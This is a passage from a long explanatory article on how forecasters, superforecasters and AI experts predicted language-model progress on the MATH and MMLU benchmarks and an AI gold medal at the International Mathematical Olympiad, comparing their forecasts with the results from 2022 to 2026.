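One participant in the contest thought its forecasters were less well informed and that the tool for drawing a distribution was still poor. They also recalled that the site displayed the current record next to the question, which is useful but may lead people who know little about the subject to forecast a number close to it. They asked whether some forecasts were left over from 2021 and had never been updated, but nobody answered publicly.

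The same participant stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI already had the model in August 2022, when forecasting closed on Hypermind, but didn't announce it until March 2023. The other participants were therefore predicting a score that was already available to a few people. Some readers thought forecasting platforms should welcome insiders because their knowledge improves the forecast. Others replied that people who have promised to keep a secret can't bet on it.

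Hypermind's median forecast for MATH missed by about a point more than Metaculus's, but its distribution was narrower and still contained the result, so Steinhardt rated Hypermind's forecast the better of the two. This makes it hard to attribute all of Hypermind's errors to the interface.

### Were the reasons right?

A forecast can be close by luck, so in August 2023 Steinhardt compared his list of improvements with what OpenAI had done on MATH. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the work. The researchers started from GPT-4 before its training as a chatbot and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. They then had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those so that it would write one step per line. Finally, the model wrote 1,860 solutions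 to each test problem, and a majority vote over these gave the 69.6%.

The paper was mainly about a better way to choose among the model's solutions. People read 75,000 solutions and marked each step as right, wrong or unclear, giving 800,000 labels. The team used the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. It scores a solution by multiplying these probabilities. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18. Picking the solution with the highest score solved 78.2% of the problems, 8.6 points more than voting.

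That score didn't count because the forecasting question ruled out training on the test set, and Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems into the training data to get enough material for labelling. Testing on the remaining 500 was sound, since the reward model had not seen them, but the result still broke the question's rule. Had the 78.2% counted, it would have been at roughly the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and his forecasts for both benchmarks would have been too low.

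The table sets his estimates from before the result against his breakdown afterwards, in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | July 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better than majority vote | 8, up to 25 | 0 (about 10 in the ineligible result) |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
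| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training text | not considered | 2 |

The second column is guesswork too. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data, and nobody had run the experiments that would separate these effects. The 8 points for chain-of-thought are the least certain. Lightman and colleagues write that they trained the model on its own solutions only to fix the format. Steinhardt suspected the training had also improved the model, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on grade-school word problems from 74% to 82%.

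If his breakdown is about right, he had named most of the sources of improvement but misjudged how much some of them would contribute. He had been thinking about better prompts, but the improvement came from better training. He hadn't considered that a newer model might go backwards in some respect, yet GPT-4's extra mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for Minerva's. He had also expected only a few of the improvements he listed to happen, and nearly all of them did.

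GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU after seeing five sample questions, without chain-of-thought, voting or looking anything up. Steinhardt had expected general scaling to provide most of the gain, and it contributed somewhat more than he expected. He had also expected better prompting to contribute, and was surprised that nobody had formally tested it on MMLU. He called this a near miss. The *Gemini* report later gave GPT-4 a score of 87.3% with chain-of-thought and 32 samples per question, only 0.9 points higher.

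### Which scores count

By 2024 the rules had become more important, because the same model could have several quite different scores.

Whether models could use code was never quite settled. Hendrycks had ruled out calculators and scripts early in 2022, but only in a comment on a different Metaculus question. In his forecast, Steinhardt listed calculators among the things that might raise the score, and gave a 50% chance that someone would try one if a big lab worked on mathematics. One reader argued that banning calculators makes no sense for a machine, since the calculator runs on the same hardware and a network could in principle contain one. Hendrycks argued that exams ban particular tools without banning mental arithmetic, and that the same line can be drawn for models. The dispute didn't affect the results, because the 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter appeared six weeks after the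 June 2023 deadline, and by June 2024 a model without tools had scored higher.

The 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues held back became a separate benchmark, MATH-500. Their paper calls it a representative subset, though it is sometimes described online as the hardest part of MATH. OpenAI uses it for every model from o1 on in *simple-evals*, its public collection of test code and results. The June 2023 result of 69.6% came from these 500 problems. The 94.8% at which Barnett's separate MATH question resolved on 1 January 2025 probably did too, since OpenAI had published that figure for o1. Using fewer problems makes scores somewhat noisier. The standard error on 500 problems is 1.8 points at a score of 78% and 0.6 points at 98%.

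Repeated sampling made the most difference. The rules did not mention it, but Minerva's 50.3% had counted even though it used 64 solutions per problem, so later forecasters could assume that repeated sampling was allowed. On MMLU, it determined whether Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model, beat GPT-4's March 2023 score of 86.4%. The *Gemini* report gives Gemini Ultra 90.04% with 32 chains of thought per question and 83.7% with a single answer.

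### June 2024 and June 2025

In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025. For MMLU, they were 88% and 93%. The table compares these forecasts with the best eligible scores and with the MATH medians from the 2021 Hypermind contest. "At least" marks scores that another lab may have beaten.

| Benchmark and date | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score | Metaculus miss in points | Metaculus miss in log-odds |
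|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | −0.22 |
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 83% | 91.1% | +8.1 | +0.74 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 98.2% | +10.2 | +2.01 |
| MMLU, June 2024 | | 88% | at least 90.0% | +2.0 | +0.21 |
| MMLU, June 2025 | | 93% | at least 93.3% | +0.3 | +0.05 |

The June 2024 score for MATH is the least certain. In March 2025, Metaculus displayed 91.1 next to its MATH question without explaining the number. It matches a score that Google published in May 2024 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. That model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. With a single attempt, it scored 80.6%. Steinhardt's 2022 list of improvements had a better way of choosing than majority voting at the top, and this contributed to the score a year later than he had hoped. The Metaculus median of 83% was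 8 points too low under the actual rules, but would have been 2 points too high if only single answers had counted.

By August 2023, after GPT-4, the Metaculus medians for June 2024 had risen to 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, both very close to the actual scores. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%, so the result was well within his range. The results were more surprising to superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, who had given the eventual outcomes probabilities of 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

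Google's 91.1% also passed a threshold in a public bet. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in April 2022, before Minerva, challenged people who thought that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The pair listed seven milestones, including more than 90% on MATH without a calculator and more than 80% on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and bet that at most one would happen in time. One person took the bet for the start of 2026, with $500 on each side. Another took it for 2030, staking $1,500 against the pair's $500. When Minerva came out, Barnett read the MATH problems for the first time, having relied until then on other people's descriptions. He estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine methods, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%. He conceded in March 2023, two days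 after OpenAI announced GPT-4, although he didn't think he had technically lost yet. He mostly concluded that the milestones had been much easier than he thought, and still put his median date for AI transforming human life at 2047. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

By June 2025, reasoning models could solve nearly all MATH problems. The best score that OpenAI lists is 98.2% on MATH-500, for o4-mini without tools. Metaculus forecasters in 2022 had expected 88%. In log-odds, their error was about as large as Hypermind's for June 2022, which was 1.94. Log-odds exaggerate small differences near 100%, and o4-mini's score reflects only about nine wrong answers. But even if its true rate were 96.6%, about the lowest plausible rate given 491 correct answers out of 500, the forecast error would still be 1.35.

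The forecasters had assumed that the slowdown would continue. In log-odds, their medians rose by 0.54 from 2023 to 2024 and by 0.41 from 2024 to 2025, while the actual scores rose by 1.50 and 1.67. On MATH, models' general reasoning improved before scores reached the ceiling. The forecasters' assumption was a natural one, because the last problems on many benchmarks are the hardest to solve.

Even so, updating on Minerva made the crowd's forecast much more accurate. The 2021 crowd's forecast of 52% for June 2025 was 46 points too low, while the 2022 crowd's, made three years ahead, was 10 points too low. Metaculus closed the MATH question on 29 June 2025 and still hadn't resolved it that October, more than a month after the scheduled resolution date.

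### The ceiling on MMLU

The 93% forecast for MMLU in 2025 had seemed very high. It exceeded the benchmark's estimate of expert accuracy, which was 89.8%. Steinhardt put an exclamation mark after the forecast and pointed out that it meant a single model would match specialists across dozens of subjects. The highest MMLU score OpenAI lists is 93.3%, for its o3 model at the highest reasoning setting.

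A model can't score much higher than that without reproducing the benchmark's own mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had people check 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. In some, the stored answer is wrong. Others have two correct options, or none, or leave out necessary information. More than half of the virology questions they checked had a problem.

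A perfect model would score 93.5% if it never matched the stored answer on a faulty question. In practice it would match some of them, and if it matched a quarter, as blind guessing would, it would score about 95%. It might do better on questions where two options are right and the key lists one of them. A model that had memorised the key could score higher still, but the extra points would not reflect knowledge of the subject.

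The 93% median was almost exactly right, but it put half of the probability above 93%, and much of that range was practically out of reach. Someone who had checked a few hundred questions in 2022 could have kept the same median and made the top of the distribution much narrower. They would also have known that the forecast was more likely to be slightly too high than far too low. It was nearly too high, since o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model before o3, scored 91.8%.

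## The benchmark questions of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to the 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU. Hypermind and Metaculus were open to anyone, and nobody sorted their results by background, so XPT gives the first direct comparison of the two groups on benchmark scores.

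Benchmarks were a small part of the tournament, which was mainly about the chance that AI, nuclear war or a pandemic would kill a large share of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. The organisers added shorter-term questions partly to find out whether people who are accurate about the next few years hold different views about the distant future.

### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two numbers, but she also lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so there must have been more than 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. On AI questions, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists.

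Participants first forecast alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Participants made individual forecasts throughout, though each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than the Hypermind prizes would have justified.

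The institute paid participants for accuracy and for good written explanations. For dates after 2030 it couldn't wait for results, so it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and earned more the closer they got. The benchmark questions ended in 2030, so those forecasts could be judged against actual scores.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views on existential threats. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions that would resolve too far in the future for a wrong answer to embarrass them. Dropout and fatigue also contributed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth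 of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, people were tired and no longer had to post in the forum.

The experts did change their forecast on one AI question, perhaps in the wrong direction. Their initial estimate for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030 was much higher than the superforecasters', and they lowered it after discussion. Both groups finished at around $100 million to $180 million, according to a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra, who expected a single run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

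### What the two groups predicted

Three of the questions were about language benchmarks. Participants forecast the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2024 and 2030. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages long enough that a model can't answer by picking out a sentence or two.

The table gives the MATH forecasts for 2024, with three forecasts from other rounds for comparison.

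| Forecaster | Approximate date | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | September 2021 | 31% | |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | 83% | |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | 80.7% | 97.5% |
| XPT superforecasters, first stage | July 2022 | | 55% |
| XPT superforecasters, final stage | October 2022 | at most about 78% | about 93% |
| XPT AI experts, final stage | October 2022 | 80% | 95% |
| Best score | June 2024 | 91.1% | |

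The two figures for the superforecasters' final stage are estimates based on a comparison in *AI forecasting two years in*. In August 2023, Steinhardt checked the probability Metaculus forecasters gave to the 2024 score exceeding each group's 95th percentile. They gave about 25% for the superforecasters' 95th percentile and 15% for the experts', which was a score of 95%. The Metaculus median was 88.9%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been between 88.9% and 95%, probably near 93%. Steinhardt also noted that the superforecasters' median and 95th percentile were further apart than the experts'. The experts' were 15 points apart on MATH, which puts the superforecasters' median at 78% or lower.

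The experts' median was almost the same as Steinhardt's, but their upper limit was lower, a difference he attributed to his practice in calibration. The actual score did not exceed the experts' limit. Their median was a few points below the Metaculus crowd's, even though the crowd had made its forecast about three months earlier.

In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters' median forecast for the 2024 MMLU score was 90.2%. They gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been about 90%. The experts' 95th percentile was somewhat higher, since Metaculus forecasters gave only a 30% chance of exceeding it. The best score in June 2024 was at least 90.0%, near or above the top of the range the superforecasters had considered likely.

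### How much was out-of-date information?

Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, while the tournament was getting under way. The superforecasters' first 95th percentile forecast was 55%, which left less than five points for two years of further progress. Anyone who knew about Minerva would have allowed for more, so most of the superforecasters must have been working from the old record of 6.9%, compared with which 55% looks generous.

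In log-odds, the superforecasters' initial upper limit of 55% was 2.8 above the old record, and their final limit of about 93% was 2.6 above Minerva's score. They had apparently hardly changed their view of how far a score might rise in two years, and raised their upper limit by almost 40 percentage points only because they now started from Minerva's score.

Steinhardt took the first forecast as evidence of poor intuitions, though he allowed that some people might have run out of time. Both explanations are probably partly right. Not having heard of a result a few days or weeks old doesn't show bad judgement, but a forecaster with good intuitions about benchmarks would have allowed for a result like Minerva's anyway. A 95th percentile of 55% would have been far too low even if Minerva had never existed and another model had made the same jump in 2023.

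Discussion corrected the factual part of the error. In an explanation from the final stage, one forecaster cited Steinhardt's blog, compared the 50.3% score with the 12.7% that Hypermind had predicted, and took the difference as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This was an easier kind of persuasion than the tournament's organisers had hoped for, because a published score is hard to dispute. The superforecasters may well have learned of the score from each other before they met any experts.

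Forecasters can't learn about unpublished results from a forum. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI already had in August 2022, at roughly $60 million, with a lot of uncertainty. If the estimate is right, the superforecasters' forecast was already too low when they submitted it, and they had no way to find out.

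### What a probability of 9.3% means

By mid-2025, enough dates had passed for the institute to settle 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of the four AI questions in that summary. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

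| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures must be probabilities of a range, because a forecast over possible scores gives almost no probability to any exact number, such as 91.1%. The range is probably all scores at least as high as the real one or, for the Olympiad, a gold medal at least as early as the real one. If so, the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH corresponds to an outcome percentile of about 91.

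Participants gave only the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their distribution, so finding the probability of any other score requires drawing a curve through these five points. On MATH, for example, the experts' median of 80% is 1.39 in log-odds, and their 95th percentile of 95% is 2.94, which is 1.56 higher. If the curve is a bell curve in log-odds, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is 1.56 / 1.645 = 0.95. The June 2024 score of 91.1% is 0.94 above the median, almost exactly one standard deviation, so the curve gives a probability of about 16% for a score at least that high.

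The institute's figure was 21.4%, so this rough method comes fairly close. The difference could come from averaging individual forecasts instead of drawing one curve through the group's medians. It could also come from a slightly lower official score, since 89.4% would give exactly 21.4%. The institute evidently didn't use the 94.8% that o1 had reached by the end of 2024, which would give only about 5%.

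These probabilities don't measure how far off a forecast was. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 88% for MATH and a 95th percentile of 92%, and another has a median of 50% and a 95th percentile of 95%. By the same method, both gave a score of 91.1% or higher about a one in ten chance. The first forecaster was too confident in a median that was only 3 points too low, while the second recognized that their median, which was 41 points too low, could be far off.

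The experts' median forecast on MATH was 11 points below the June 2024 score, or 0.94 in log-odds. The superforecasters' median was at least 13 points below it, or about 1.06 in log-odds. Although the experts gave the outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, their median may have been only a few points better. Both errors are much smaller than the Hypermind crowd's 60-point error for the same date, but that crowd made its forecast before Minerva.

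All three benchmark results were also inside the superforecasters' 90% intervals, since the superforecasters gave each a probability above 5%. Only the Olympiad result fell outside. The MATH and MMLU results had both fallen outside the intervals that Hypermind forecasters gave in 2021.

### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The settled questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

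Two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On a question about whether a country would use a nuclear weapon by 2024, a rule that always answers "no" scores slightly better than a thoughtful forecaster who says 2%.

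Such rules work much less well on benchmarks where scores change quickly. The next table applies simple versions of them to the record scores as of the end of June 2022. The MATH trend runs from the first published score, 6.9% in March 2021, to Minerva's score in June 2022, and the MMLU trend from 43.9% in September 2020 to Chinchilla's score in March 2022.

| Rule | MATH, June 2024 | MMLU, June 2024 |
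|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Same gain per month in percentage points | 120% | 103% |
| Same gain per month in log-odds | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Best score | 91.1% | at least 90.0% |

A forecast of no change would have been about 41 points too low on MATH and at least 22 points too low on MMLU. Extending the trend in percentage points gives impossible scores on both. Extending it in log-odds works well on MMLU and gives a score 7 points too high on MATH. That MATH forecast is closer than the experts' median in points, but its error in log-odds is twice as large as theirs. Each trend has only two data points, so one good result on MMLU is weak support for the method. The rules that beat human forecasters over 38 questions clearly didn't do so by predicting AI progress well.

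The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. It was also slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this was weak, and there was no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend rule.

Taking the median of several forecasts reduces error when people err in different directions. Suppose five people forecast 70%, 84%, 90%, 96% and 99%, and the result is 91%. Their average error is 8.4 points, but their median is off by only 1. If they instead forecast 60%, 70%, 75%, 82% and 95%, their average error is 16.2 points and their median is still off by 16. Nearly everyone in the second case is too low, so combining the forecasts removes the scatter but leaves the shared error. The AI forecasts were more like this second case.

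The forecasts for climate technology were wrong in the opposite direction:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both cases the experts were further off. On carbon capture their median was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, but each group expected faster progress in its own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so, which would help explain why experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. It also suggests that the experts did better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about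 the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was justified.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' greater accuracy on benchmarks doesn't by itself make their higher estimate more credible, because whether a very capable AI would kill anyone also depends on how people and governments would respond. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so the disagreement about extinction doesn't simply extend a disagreement about near-term progress.

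Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters seemed to do better on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar points out that their advantage came from predicting one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may be weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

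### Are experts better at forecasting AI?

The experts gave a higher probability to the actual outcome on all four AI questions. Steinhardt had thought in 2022 that experts were even worse than the crowd, but changed his mind when he saw the XPT forecasts. He had based his earlier view on hallway conversations, and suspected that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and can win money. He ranked the XPT experts just behind Metaculus and himself, followed by the XPT superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

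One way to test the two records is to multiply each group's four probabilities together. The product is 0.000031 for the superforecasters and 0.0020 for the experts. If a forecaster is calibrated and four questions are independent, the chance of getting a product of t or lower is

t × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln t.

This comes to 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. On this test, the superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, while the experts might have been unlucky.

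However, the four questions are far from independent, because the same advances in language models helped on all of them. In the extreme case, they amount to a single question about how fast language models would improve, and the average probabilities are the better guide. A calibrated forecaster would then see an outcome like the superforecasters' about one time in ten. This is some evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated, but not enough to convince someone who already trusted them.

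The measure also favours whoever expects more progress. Someone who was certain in 2022 that every benchmark would reach 100% by 2024 would have given a 100% probability to a score of 91.1% or higher, and would have beaten both groups despite being wrong. A proper scoring rule would have penalised that forecast. Since all four results were higher or earlier than the medians, the group with the higher forecasts was bound to do better on tail probabilities. The experts' medians were probably better, but the gap between 9.7% and 24.6% makes their lead look larger than the medians on MATH suggest.

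Another objection, which Steinhardt raised, is that the experts simply knew about recent papers. Minerva came out close to the first deadline, and an AI researcher was much more likely than a superforecaster to have heard of it within days. This could explain most of the gap on MATH in the first stage. It explains less of the gap in the final stage, because by the end of October Minerva had been public for four months and forecasters were citing it to each other. The experts also gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability to the result on QuALITY, a reading test that had little to do with Minerva's mathematical training.

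Experts may still have known about Flan-PaLM's 75.2% on MMLU, which Google published in October, just before forecasting closed. Some may also have known about GPT-4 before its release. The Hypermind participant who skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score also skipped it in XPT. If others knew the score and answered anyway, the experts' 25% on MMLU partly reflects inside information.

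How much this objection matters depends on what the comparison is for. A government that wants a forecast of next year's scores should ask people who read the papers, whether their advantage comes from better information or better reasoning. But testing whether experts have a better sense of how AI progresses requires giving both groups the same information first. The XPT came closest to that in its final stage, when the experts were still ahead, though their lead on MATH had shrunk.

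The small number of experts is another problem. The tournament had 32 AI specialists, but not all of them answered every question. On two questions about when advanced AI would arrive, Hadshar counts between 5 and 9 domain experts, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, one or two people could have moved the experts' median by several points. The experts also weren't typical of AI researchers. Across all fields, 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people expect AI to advance quickly, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The results therefore describe a small group of specialists willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament, and the average machine learning researcher might have done worse.

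Later accounts sometimes blur these distinctions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt for the finding that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, with MATH results in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. But he used that phrase about the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecasts, and in the post the paper cites, he concluded that the XPT experts did fairly well.

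The same paper recommends running frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking the calibration of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. Four questions are too few to compare the groups' accuracy, but dozens could be enough if they covered tests whose scores don't all rise together. XPT's remaining forecasts for MATH and MMLU won't help much, because they are for 2030 and the best scores were already close to the ceiling in 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts disagreed more about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the domain experts' was 9%, but only five domain experts answered.

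## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought the least likely of the AI results in XPT. Participants forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores by a given date, but for the Olympiad they forecast when AI would reach a given standard, so the errors in those forecasts are in years.

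### What a gold medal requires

The IMO is a yearly contest for school pupils, with up to six from each country. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging). Each solution earns 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The top half of contestants win medals and about 8% win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

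In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025-by-2025 grid except for exactly one square in every row and every column. The answer is 2,112, and that number alone would get full marks on MATH. At the IMO, an answer without a proof earns at most 1 of 7 points, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

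The IMO is a harder milestone than MATH mainly because it requires proofs. Majority voting, which had helped Minerva on MATH, doesn't work for proofs because two correct proofs rarely look alike. IMO problems also take longer. In a statement reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's 2025 attempt, estimated that top human solvers need about one minute for a MATH problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

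The score needed for gold varies from year to year. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British contestant won gold in 2026 with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem.

### Formal and written proofs

Early forecasts mostly referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2019. It required an AI to read the problems and write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there could be no dispute about marking. But somebody has to translate the problems into Lean first, and language models are trained mostly on ordinary text. The challenge gave no partial credit, so a gold medal cutoff of 29 points would require five complete solutions. The developers also had to publish the AI as open source before the contest began.

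Later questions relaxed these rules. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* accepted formal or ordinary written proofs of the 2025 problems, provided the AI kept to the human time limits.

The open-source requirement made a large difference to the Metaculus forecast. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened on Metaculus in March 2021. The forecast date hardly moved after Minerva's result in June 2022. A mathematician following the question was surprised and wondered whether too few people were taking part. By late 2024 the median was July 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date before March 2025. After Google and OpenAI reached gold-level scores in July 2025, the Metaculus estimate was August 2026, because neither company had released its model. Some people had anticipated this problem. *I bet $500 on AI winning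 the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet on similar terms without the open-source condition.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had been arguing over whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden leaps. In November 2021, they chose the IMO as a disagreement that would be settled soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests could win gold at that contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky also called the open-source rule a foolish obstacle, in a remark quoted in Christiano's post, and said his probability was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

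Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting credibility rather than money, using the logarithmic score. Yudkowsky had assigned gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, a gain of one bit. If not, Christiano would gain a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought doubling anyone's weight was far too strong when neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less.

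He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the outcome. He wrote that an AI gold medal by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Christiano, who had competed at the IMO in 2008, at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests. He raised his estimate to 8% within a week, after reading past problems and checking the medal cutoffs. Some geometry problems and three-variable inequalities are hard for people but can be solved by long mechanical calculation, so a fairly limited program might win gold if a contest happened to include enough of them. Another former contestant pointed to 2015, when a specialised program could perhaps have solved five problems and scored 35 while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

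Other people expected more progress. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, though Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. A Manifold market on the bet stood at 58% early on, until one trader pushed it down to 40%. The 40% price was much closer to the eventual result than either man's forecast, but the trader noted that an inflated price could easily persist because correcting it meant locking up play money for years.

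### What XPT participants expected

In the final XPT forecasts of October 2022, the superforecasters' median year for an AI gold was 2035, and the domain experts' was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports probabilities of 2.3% from the superforecasters and 8.6% from the domain experts for a gold by 2025.

The experts' 8.6% is almost the same as the 8% Christiano gave before Minerva. Even allowing for the XPT participants having one fewer IMO left in which AI could succeed, Minerva's results on MATH seem to have had little effect on their forecasts. This wasn't unreasonable, because an IMO marker would have given few points to solutions in which Minerva reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

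Forecasts rose a lot before the event. In the first half of 2025, traders put the chance at about 45% on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market about the bet. Christiano explained there how he would judge the bet. He would accept formal or written proofs, and the AI could generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one to submit. But it had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, and its developers couldn't adjust the AI after seeing the problems or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt.

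### The results from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Developer | Score | Conditions | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 | Problems translated into Lean, two to three days | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | Written proofs, contest time limits | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | Written proofs, contest time limits, no tools or internet | Three former IMO medallists |
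| 2026 | RedNote | 42 | Time limit, no human help | IMO organisers |

Google's 2024 score was one point short of gold. Even a gold score wouldn't have settled the bet, because the system took far too long.

In 2025 Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved the first five problems but not Problem 6, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold medal cutoff. Google used a version of its Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The model was given extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions to consult, and general hints about IMO problems. Wei described OpenAI's system as a general reasoning model that was not built for the IMO. In 2021, as Steinhardt's doctoral student, he had predicted a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

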